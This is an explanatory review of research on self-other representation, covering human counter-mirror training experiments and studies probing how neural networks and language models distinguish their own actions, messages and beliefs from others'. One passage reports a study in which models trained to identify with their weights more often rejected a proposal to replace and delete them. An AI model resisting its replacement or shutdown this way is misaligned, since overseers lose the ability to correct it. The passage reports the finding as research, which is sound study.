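Early in training, people probably apply a rule such as "if index, then little". If they still depended on that rule a day later, the new response should have arrived later than the old one. The two responses had similar timing, which Cavallo and colleagues take as a sign that both use a similarly direct route. However, a non-significant difference in a group of 18 doesn't show that the timing was identical. Also, one team measured the acceleration of the hand, while the other measured the size of the muscle response. Guidali and colleagues (2026) report that stimulation studies still differ on the best moment to detect mirror responses.

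In *Does experience modulate automatic imitation?*, Genovese, Fanghella and colleagues (2026), including Guido Barchiesi, revisited the question by measuring reaction times in 80 participants, far more than in the earlier experiments. Participants bent or stretched their fingers according to a coloured cue while a hand on the screen did one or the other. The cue could appear before the hand moved, at the same moment or up to 400 milliseconds later. Half the participants then completed 720 trials of counter-mirror training, and the other half trained with matching movements.

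The table gives the automatic imitation effect in the counter-mirror group, in milliseconds, for the delays at which the group showed one before training.

| Cue appears after the observed movement by | Before training | After training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 23.2 | 21.0 | 10% |
| 100 ms | 46.8 | 31.2 | 33% |
| 200 ms | 46.9 | 23.2 | 51% |
| 300 ms | 39.3 | 21.5 | 45% |
| 400 ms | 34.2 | 16.6 | 52% |

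Training significantly reduced the effect at every delay except zero. The group that had trained with matching movements showed no such pattern. Even at zero delay, the observed movement had time to influence people's responses, which came about 350 to 400 milliseconds after it appeared. If training changes the motor system's response within 200 milliseconds, as Cavallo and colleagues found, we might expect it to reduce the effect at zero delay too.

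The result at zero delay is less precise than it looks. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction, calculated from the reported statistics, runs from about −6 to 11 milliseconds. This just excludes a reduction by half, like the one at the longer delays, but not a reduction by a third, like the one at 100 milliseconds.

Genovese and colleagues favour an explanation with two routes: a fast, rigid one that produces imitation and a slower, flexible one that training can change. They also consider that people may have learned to suppress the movement they saw, and that this suppression takes time to build up. They don't rule out that much longer training would change the early effect too.

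The change of setting may also have contributed by weakening the effect of training, given what happened in the red and blue surroundings. During training, the hands always appeared as if they were the participant's own and there was no coloured cue, whereas in the tests the hands appeared at random angles. But to explain the whole pattern, the change would have to have weakened the effect most at zero delay.

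### Changing a link and explaining its origin

The main objection to inferring the link's origin from these experiments is that learning can also change an evolved link. Press and colleagues describe two versions of this idea. Mirror responses might be present at birth but open to change through later learning. Or evolution might only have made certain cells more likely to acquire mirror responses, without preventing those cells from learning other things.

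Suppose three explanations of the link between seeing and doing are equally likely: it is learned, it is evolved but changeable, or it is evolved and fixed. Suppose also that retraining would reverse the link in 90 per cent of experiments if it is learned, 80 per cent if it is evolved but changeable, and 5 per cent if it is evolved and fixed. If we then observe a reversal, the probabilities of the three explanations become 51, 46 and 3 per cent. This practically rules out a fixed link but gives us almost no help in deciding between the other two explanations.

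Press and colleagues reply that if matching actions matters so much for understanding others, evolution should have protected this adaptation against environmental changes as brief as an afternoon of unusual finger movements. They also point out that there was no independent evidence for the hybrid explanations. The associative account needs only one process to explain mirror responses to actions, the sound of tearing paper and coloured shapes.

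The argument from protection would be stronger if training removed the old link. Natural selection can only protect a trait against conditions common enough to matter, and presumably few of our ancestors spent an hour closing their hand every time they saw another hand open. The link also seems to have some protection, since the training had little effect in different surroundings and, in Genovese and colleagues' experiment, no detectable effect at zero delay.

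The dependence on surroundings also doesn't show that the matching link was learned. Cook, Dickinson and Heyes explain it by the matching link being learned before the counter-mirror link, but an inborn link would also have come first. The experiment with grey shapes shows that a new association can carry over to other surroundings, but not that the older link began as an association.

Results from adults may also not apply to infants. *The functions of imitative behaviour in humans* (Farmer, Ciaunica and Hamilton, 2018) describes a hybrid account by Ermanno Quadrelli and Chiara Turati that gives learning a central role but emphasises critical periods early in life. On that view, the same training could have different effects at different ages. Farmer and colleagues still think the evidence favours general learning. Besides the experiments on adults, they cite a large longitudinal study that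 found no convincing evidence that newborns imitate faces, hand movements or sounds. That study bears more directly on how the link begins than the adult experiments do, but a link absent at birth could still mature later without the relevant experience.

The 2008 scanner study describes an experiment that would directly test where the link between seeing and doing comes from. An infant would grow up without seeing her own actions, surrounded by systems that moved a foot whenever she moved a hand. If experience forms the link, seeing a foot move should come to activate her brain's plans for moving a hand. The researchers called the experiment cruel and trained adults instead.

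### Retraining an artificial network

In an artificial network, reversal is even weaker evidence of a learned origin, because training can change every weight. Suppose a programmer gives one network a link of 0.9 from seeing an onion to carrying one, and an otherwise identical network learns the same link from experience. Each step of ordinary gradient descent depends only on the current weights, the input and the target, so the same counter-mirror trials will reverse both links at the same rate.

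Self-other overlap fine-tuning, which Carauleanu and colleagues described in 2024, is a related way to retrain a language model. It brings the model's activations for text about itself closer to its activations for text about others. A simple way to do this would be to add a loss such as

L = ‖h_self − h_other‖²,

where h_self and h_other are the activations for two texts that differ only in whom they are about. The loss is zero when the activations are identical.

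Counter-mirror training changes which observed and performed actions occur together and lets the network adjust its own representation, whereas overlap training optimizes the representation directly. Success at this shows that the model can have more overlap, but not that correlated experience would have produced any. The same problem arose with the robot of Seker and colleagues, whose training forced images and joint angles into a shared code. The overlap loss also falls if the model stops distinguishing whom a text is about, so it would be useful to check whether the model can still answer questions that depend on this.

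### Speed, damage, context and relearning

A counter-mirror experiment on the kitchen agent could start with a network in which a probe trained to decode the agent's own actions also decodes its partner's. Researchers would then retrain the agent to fetch a bowl when its partner carries an onion, and to carry an onion when its partner fetches a bowl. How retraining changes the network would be more informative than whether the agent's behaviour eventually reverses.

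The number of training steps needed to reverse the link depends on the learning rate, so it means little without a control. One control is to train the network to respond to two coloured lights that it has never had to use. If it learns the lights in 1,000 steps but needs 3,000 to reverse its responses to the partner's actions, the old link is probably slowing it down, provided that it can tell the lights apart as easily as the actions. The human finger experiment lacks this comparison because its control group practised a pairing that people already knew.

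Researchers could also repeat the cross-decoding at every layer, much as the stimulation studies repeated their measurements at different moments. The probe might still read the partner's actions correctly in the early layers but reverse them in the later ones. If so, retraining would have left the early representation of the partner's action in place and changed what the network does with it.

The damage that retraining does to other abilities can show whether a network uses the same units for its own actions and its partner's. Suppose a hidden unit receives one input when the network carries an onion and another when its partner does, each through a weight of 1, and passes its activation on through a third weight of 1. The output is 1 whichever cook carries the onion. We then retrain the network to output −1 when its partner carries the onion, using a learning rate of 0.2 and no trials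 in which the network carries it.

| Steps completed | Output for partner's onion | Output for own onion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.33 |

The response to the network's own onion deteriorates because it depends on the same outgoing weight. With a separate hidden unit for each cook, it would have stayed at 1. In a real network, retraining on a narrow task can damage many abilities, so researchers should check whether the network's own cooking deteriorates more than an unrelated skill, such as navigating the kitchen. In the human scanner study, researchers found no difference between the two groups' brain activity when participants performed actions themselves. The counter-mirror training apparently changed the brain's response to seeing an action without noticeably changing its activity when performing one.

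Testing the network in new surroundings would show whether the old link survives, but the test needs the same control as in people. Suppose a single linear unit links seeing the partner carry an onion to carrying one itself, with a weight of 0.9. A second input, with a weight of 0, is on only when the partner carries an onion in a red kitchen. We retrain the unit in the red kitchen until seeing the onion no longer produces the response. Both weights change equally, to 0.45 and −0.45. The response is then 0 in the red kitchen but 0.45 in a blue one.

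If the same unit learns a completely new response in the red kitchen, the two weights rise to 0.5 each, so the response is 1 in the red kitchen and 0.5 in the blue one. The unit's learning therefore always depends on the surroundings, whereas people's did so only when the new pairing conflicted with an old one. A network would have to show the same difference between new and conflicting pairings before we could compare its behaviour with theirs.

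Relearning can reveal what remains of a link that no longer affects behaviour. Suppose the link's strength is again the product of two weights, and retraining reduces the second to 0 but leaves the first at 0.9. The link then has no effect, and an untrained link with two weights of 0.1 has almost none. If we train each link's strength towards 1 at a learning rate of 0.2, the old link passes 0.5 on the fourth trial and the untrained one on the thirteenth. Fast relearning shows that part of the old structure survived, whether a programmer built it or the network learned it.

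To study the origin of the link, researchers can train a network from random weights with a partner that always does the opposite, a kind of experience that the scanner study ruled out for an infant. This would add a third kind of partner to the two-by-two experiment. If the network has separate inputs for each cook's actions, it should learn the opposite pairing as easily as the matching one, because swapping the partner's two inputs turns one kind of training into the other and random starting weights favour neither.

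The two kinds of training are no longer equivalent if the network receives the kitchen as an image. An onion looks much the same in either cook's hands, and image-processing networks usually apply the same weights to every part of the picture. The matching pairing may therefore have an advantage before training begins, which would be the closest thing in such a network to an inborn bias. Researchers could estimate this advantage by comparing how quickly untrained networks learn the matching and opposite pairings.

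## How language models represent themselves and other agents

In the kitchen game, the network controls one cook and observes the other, so its own actions are easy to tell apart from the ones it observes. For a language model, this distinction depends on the stage of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text by many writers. It predicts a question and its reply in the same way, and neither is its own action. Later training teaches it to write the assistant's messages in conversations with a user.

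The change is visible in the loss. If x₁, x₂, … are the tokens of a text, the loss is

L = −Σ mᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In pretraining, mᵢ is 1 for every token. When developers train the model on example conversations, they usually keep mᵢ at 1 for the assistant's tokens and set it to 0 for everyone else's. The model still reads the user's messages, but errors in predicting them no longer change its weights.

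From then on, we can count the assistant's messages as the model's own actions, and the user's messages and anything other agents do in the text as observed actions. The model handles both with the same weights, and each message it writes becomes part of the input for the next one. We would therefore expect a shared code, since separate codes would mean learning much of the language twice. The model also needs some way to represent who is speaking, like the actor unit in the toy network. The chat template helps by putting a header before each message that names its source as the user, the assistant or the system (whose messages give the developer's instructions).

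Even so, it isn't obvious what a model's "I" refers to. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained models to identify with their weights, the running process, their model family, their goal or their preferences. The training examples only defined the model's identity and expressed no wishes. Before training, the models counted an identical copy running elsewhere as themselves in fewer than 1 per cent of answers. After training, models that identified with their weights did so in 70 per cent of answers, and models that identified with the running process did so in none.

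Models that identified with their weights rejected a proposal to replace and delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than before. This shows that training can change what a model treats as its own without changing its architecture, although the evidence comes from the models' answers, not their internal representations.

### Marking a message and recognising it

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, examined 25 open-weight models. They put the same 150 short, neutral descriptions, word for word, in assistant, user and system messages. The models had not written the assistant versions, so the experiment tests whether a model distinguishes messages by their assigned role, not whether it can identify its own writing.

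At each layer, the researchers measured the distance D between the activations for the assistant (A), user (U) and system (S) versions, and calculated

R_A = D_US / ((D_AU + D_AS) / 2).

Suppose the user and system versions are 2 units apart, and the assistant version is 6 units from each. R_A is then 2/6, or 0.33, while the corresponding ratios for the user and the system are both 6/4, or 1.5. R_A is the smallest because the assistant version is farthest from the other two.

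A layer counted as marking the assistant's message if R_A was the smallest ratio in at least 80 per cent of 75 test descriptions. A model met the criterion if it had at least one such layer beyond the first third of its depth, and 13 of the 25 models did. The researchers also tested recognition by asking the models who had written each message. A model counted as recognising its own messages if it answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for assistant messages than for user or system messages.

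| | Recognises its messages | Does not recognise them |
|---|---|---|
| Marks its messages | 7 models | 6 models |
| Does not mark them | 0 models | 12 models |

If marking and recognition were unrelated, there would be only a 1,716/480,700 probability, or about 0.004, that all seven models that recognise their messages would be among the 13 that mark them. This calculation treats the models as independent, although several come from the same developer and probably share training methods. The six models in the top right corner also illustrate the difference between information that is present in a network and information that the network uses for a particular task.

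The criterion for marking is also a poor guide to the size of the difference. Li and colleagues measured this size by how much the role changed the model's predictions for the next word. In models that recognised their messages, the assistant version differed from the user and system versions about five times as much as those two differed from each other. In models that only marked their messages, it differed 1.3 times as much.

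### Editing the mark

To find out whether recognition depends on the mark, Li and colleagues used a form of activation patching. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which the assistant and user versions of a message differed most. If the columns of B are these directions, x is the activation for the assistant version and y is the activation for the user version, the edit is

x ← x + (yB − xB)Bᵀ.

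This gives the assistant's message the user's values along the eight directions and leaves everything else unchanged. The researchers tested it on six models, and tested one of them both with and without written reasoning before the answer. In all seven cases, the rate of "you" answers fell to 7 per cent or less.

The reverse edit made the models attribute more of the user's messages to themselves, though the effect ranged from 9 to 126 per cent of the normal difference between the two roles. The edits didn't simply damage the models, because under every edit they still gave at least 93 per cent correct answers when asked for the last number in the message or the product of two numbers.

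The mark also affected behaviour when nobody asked about authorship. In a guessing game, the writer of one message said they had chosen a secret number. The model should wait for a guess if the assistant wrote that message, and make a guess if the user did. In the five cases where the unedited model could play properly, the edits changed its role in the predicted direction and never in the opposite one.

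This is good causal evidence that the model encodes who is speaking in a way that researchers can change without affecting the message's content. It fits the shared-code account but doesn't test the account's other claim, that the model represents an action the same way whether the user or the assistant performs it. We could test that claim by training a probe to distinguish promises from refusals in the assistant's messages and then applying it to the user's.

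The cause of the mark is less certain, because some templates add formatting only to the assistant's messages. Qwen3.8-27B marked its messages at all 64 layers, but its template adds an empty reasoning block to them. Without that block, only nine layers marked the message, and the probability of answering "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10. Recognition declined less when the model reasoned before answering. Two other models had the mark although their templates add no such formatting, so formatting doesn't explain the mark in general. However, Qwen's immediate answers seem to depend heavily on it.

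The mark must come from training in at least one case, because two earlier Qwen models with the same architecture don't have it. Li and colleagues suspect that it forms when developers use reinforcement learning to train a model to act as an agent, which has to keep its own records apart from messages and tool results. They propose testing this by comparing checkpoints from before and after such training. Their explanation would fit the kitchen experiments, in which agents encoded more about their partner when the information was useful.

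### The self or the next speaker

Researchers often compare "self" and "other" by reading a model's activations just before the assistant replies. At that point, the model is predicting what the next speaker will say. An apparent self-representation could therefore be a representation of whoever speaks next.

*The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) identified a direction associated with painful situations in 25 open-weight models. In all of them, activity along this direction was higher when the user insulted the assistant or repeatedly rejected its work than when the user described their own suffering. This difference looks like a distinction between self and other.

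The researchers then swapped the roles so that the assistant spoke all the lines, including the insults and the descriptions of suffering. They measured the activations just before the user replied. The difference remained in all 25 models, at a median of 0.77 of its original size. If the direction followed the assistant, the difference should have disappeared or reversed.

In another test, they removed the chat template and gave the second speaker one of nine identities, including Marie Curie and a talking teapot. The difference stayed the same or grew slightly. It fell to 0.22 of its original size only when the lines became dialogue between two characters in a book the user was writing. But this framing also roughly halved the overall variation between conversations, so part of the drop is unrelated to whom the words address.

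Tagliabue and colleagues consider these results consistent with a direction that tracks the reply position, but not conclusive. The models may not have adopted the identities they were given, and every reading came just before a reply. The role swap also reduced the difference somewhat, so the assistant's role may also have an effect, though a smaller one.

Li and colleagues avoided this problem in their main measurement. Their models process text from left to right, so the activations on a message can't depend on who replies to it, and the next message came from the user in all three versions. The mark does follow the assistant's role, though, so a model would presumably apply it to any text that the template attributes to the assistant, whoever wrote it.

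### Two models with a shared memory

As a language model processes text, it stores "keys" and "values" for each token in a key-value cache, which it uses later to find and retrieve information. Some systems let one model access another's cache directly instead of exchanging text, which raises the question of whether the receiving model can distinguish the other model's information from its own.

Xu (2026), in *Mine or Yours?*, linked two copies of the same model. Each copy read a card about choosing a delivery plan, and the two cards set different priorities, such as speed and reliability. Only the partner's card mentioned a surcharge for Thursday deliveries. The receiver then read both caches at once. For each attention head, a component that retrieves information from earlier tokens, the result was

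retrieved = own + β(partner − own), with β = wZ_partner / (Z_own + wZ_partner).

Here "own" and "partner" are what the head would retrieve from each cache alone, Z is the total attention weight on each cache, and w sets how much the partner's cache counts. If Z is the same for both caches, β is 1/2 at w = 1 and 2/3 at w = 2. The head outputs a blend of the two, and any information about which agent each part belongs to has to come from the contents of the caches.

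In 600 episodes with each of two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, the receiver always reported the partner's surcharge correctly, so the information had reached it. But when asked which priority it had received at the start, it named the partner's in 49 per cent of answers. It never made this mistake without the link. Each priority belonged to either copy equally often, so we would expect a receiver that ignored ownership to name the partner's about half the time.

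To make the owner clearer, Xu rewrote the partner's card in the third person and put the owner's name next to the priority, but this made little difference. Qwen still gave the priority as its own in 48 per cent of answers. When the priority appeared in a signed text message, neither model ever gave it as its own.

Position mattered more in Qwen than in Llama. Each key encodes its token's position in the text, and the partner's cache had occupied the same positions as the receiver's. When Xu shifted the partner's cache to the positions just before the receiver's text, the error rate fell to 5 per cent in Qwen but only to 43 per cent in Llama.

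Even in Qwen, the shift didn't help the receiver distinguish its own priority from its partner's. When asked for the partner's priority, it answered correctly in 17 per cent of cases before the shift and 13 per cent after. Llama's figure fell from 41 to 32 per cent. The shift had made the partner's priority a less likely answer to either question, so the error rate fell because the receiver ignored the information, not because it attributed it correctly.

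One possible explanation is that both copies had read their cards as instructions to themselves. A marker of a message's source would then be the same in both caches and wouldn't distinguish them. This is speculation, because Xu did not probe the models' internal representations.

The confusion also extended to a bystander called Robin. When the two cards gave different priorities for Robin, the receiver used the partner's version in about half of its answers. The models had trouble keeping two sources apart in general, so their errors about themselves aren't evidence of a fault in machinery specific to the self.

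### Actors and beliefs in stories

To represent other agents' actions in a text, a model first has to work out who did what. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) points out that common sense is often enough to do this. Readers can tell who kicked what in "the ball was kicked by the boy" without relying on grammar, but they need grammar to tell who pushed whom in "the chef was pushed by the painter". A model that relies on plausibility could seem to track actors in sentences like the first and fail on sentences like the second.

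*A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (Lee, Nair and Feldman, 2024) repeated psychologists' experiments on people to test whether language models detect when a verb fits the participants' roles. For example, a waiter serving a customer is more plausible than a customer serving a waiter, although the words are the same. The models distinguished plausible from implausible verbs, but none reproduced the more selective pattern found in people. These results show some sensitivity to roles, but they don't show that the models process roles as people do.

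Agents' actions often depend on their beliefs. In a classic story, Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue cupboard, and someone moves it to a green one while he is out. Maxi should look for it in the blue cupboard, even though the reader knows it is in the green one.

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) used stories of this type to train probes on every attention head of a model. Some probes predicted what the main character believed, and others what an all-knowing observer believed. The most informative heads were in the middle layers, where accuracy exceeded 80 per cent. Probes on single heads could also distinguish the four combinations of the two beliefs reasonably well.

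"Self" in the paper's title refers to the all-knowing observer. This is an odd use of the word because the probe for this observer predicts what is true in the story, which is information the model needs even if it doesn't represent itself. The probe for the character's belief could also rely on something simpler, such as whether the text says the character saw the object move.

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, report that shifting activations along the probes' directions changed the models' performance, including on tasks that the probes had not trained on. This is causal evidence that the directions influence answers about beliefs. They also describe a 2024 study by Bortoletto and colleagues, which found better representations of beliefs in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions. Representations of the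 all-knowing view stayed fairly stable when the wording of the prompt changed. Representations of other people's beliefs did not, even when the change should have made no difference.

Two later studies applied similar methods to models that process video. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) selected the heads with the most accurate probes and changed the activations based on the boundaries those probes had learned. In *Video-Only ToM* (2026), the heads that responded to tasks about other people's mental states were mainly in the middle layers, while heads throughout the network responded to visual noise. Information about these tasks is therefore easy to read in the middle layers, but the heads that responded to them may be just as informative about other kinds of reasoning.

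### Opponents in strategic games

In studies that use stories, researchers usually ask the model directly about another agent. A game can show whether the model uses the same kind of information to choose its own actions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compared what probes could read about an opponent from three open-weight models with what the models reported and how they played.

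In the simplest game, the model and its opponent repeatedly chose between actions A and B. The opponent chose A with a fixed probability, which the model had to estimate from earlier rounds. The researchers also used a version of poker with a hidden card and a word game in which one player has to conceal that they don't know the secret word. They trained linear probes on the activations at the last token before the model's move.

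The probes were more accurate than the models' own reports for four of five hidden properties of the games. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers used a cruder method instead of a trained probe. The models' activations can therefore contain more information than their reports.

A linear predictor given only the raw game data did almost as well as the probe at estimating the opponent's strategy, which is roughly the proportion of rounds in which the opponent chose A. But the predictor was close to chance at identifying which of two described types the opponent belonged to. The probe's success at identifying the type is therefore better evidence that the model had computed information about the opponent than its success at estimating the strategy.

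The researchers also probed for individual moves. In round 15, the opponent's moves from the first and latest rounds were easiest to read, and those from the middle rounds were hardest. The prompt lists every move, so this result shows which moves remain easy to read when the model chooses, not which ones it inferred.

To test whether the models used their information about the opponent, Sobotka and colleagues added a probe's direction to the activations. In the simplest game, this brought the model's choices closer to those it made against the corresponding opponent in around 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent by chance. In poker, the effect on one model was no better than chance. The decoded information therefore influenced choices only weakly, at least along these directions.

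The study's best-known number warrants more caution. In about 95 per cent of the simple games, the model would have earned more by playing the best response to the opponent strategy read by the probe. The researchers interpret this as a failure to turn beliefs into actions. But in an example game they print, B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points, depending on the opponent's move, and A earns 4.2 or 4.4, so B is better whatever the opponent does. If all the payoffs are random and independent, half of all games have an action that is better whatever the opponent does.

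A model that chooses A in such a game plays badly, but not because it fails to use its information about the opponent. We could measure the value of that information by comparing the best response to the probe's estimate with the best response when assuming the opponent is equally likely to choose A or B, since only the difference between them depends on knowing the opponent.

The models also sometimes played well without a readable representation of the opponent's type. Sobotka and colleagues made the type progressively harder to infer. In the hardest version, the probes were least accurate, but the larger models chose the best response more often than in the easier versions. The researchers suggest that the models may have responded directly to the earlier moves and the payoffs, without first representing the opponent's type.

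### Agents, photographs and coins

van Duijn and colleagues describe what they regard as the decisive experiment on beliefs. It would change a model's representation of another player's beliefs during a game such as Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players have to reason about each other without anyone asking them to. To their knowledge, nobody has done this. The steering experiments by Sobotka and colleagues come close, because their models were choosing moves rather than answering questions. However, the directions represented the opponent's strategy or cards, not what the opponent believed.

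Such an experiment would show that a model uses its representation of another agent, but not that the representation is specialised for agents. The model might represent any source that disagrees with reality in the same way, and texts contain many such sources. For example, a photograph taken before someone moved Maxi's chocolate still shows it in the blue cupboard, where Maxi still believes it is. Psychologists use stories about outdated photographs to separate reasoning about beliefs from reasoning about representations in general.

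The same comparison would work for language models. Researchers could silence the heads that carry Maxi's belief, then ask the model where he will look and what the photograph shows. If both answers get worse, the heads probably represent what is true according to some source, whether or not that source is an agent. If only the answer about Maxi gets worse, that would suggest the heads are specialised for agents. A double dissociation would also require heads whose removal affects only the answer about the photograph. None of the belief studies above reports this test, and their probes would succeed whether or not the heads are specialised.

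With few changes, the prompts used by Sobotka and colleagues could test how a model represents actions. Each round has the form "You played action B, and Player 1 played action B." Researchers could train a probe on the model's own earlier moves and test it on the opponent's. The probe might succeed just by detecting the letter, so they should describe the two players' moves in different words.

Researchers could then remove the directions that carry the opponent's moves. If the model's memory of its own moves stayed intact, its moves and the opponent's would have at least partly separate codes. The opponent's code might still not be specific to agents, which a further version of the prompt could test by replacing Player 1 with a coin. If the same directions also carry the results of the coin tosses, they represent entries in a list of events rather than the actions of another agent.
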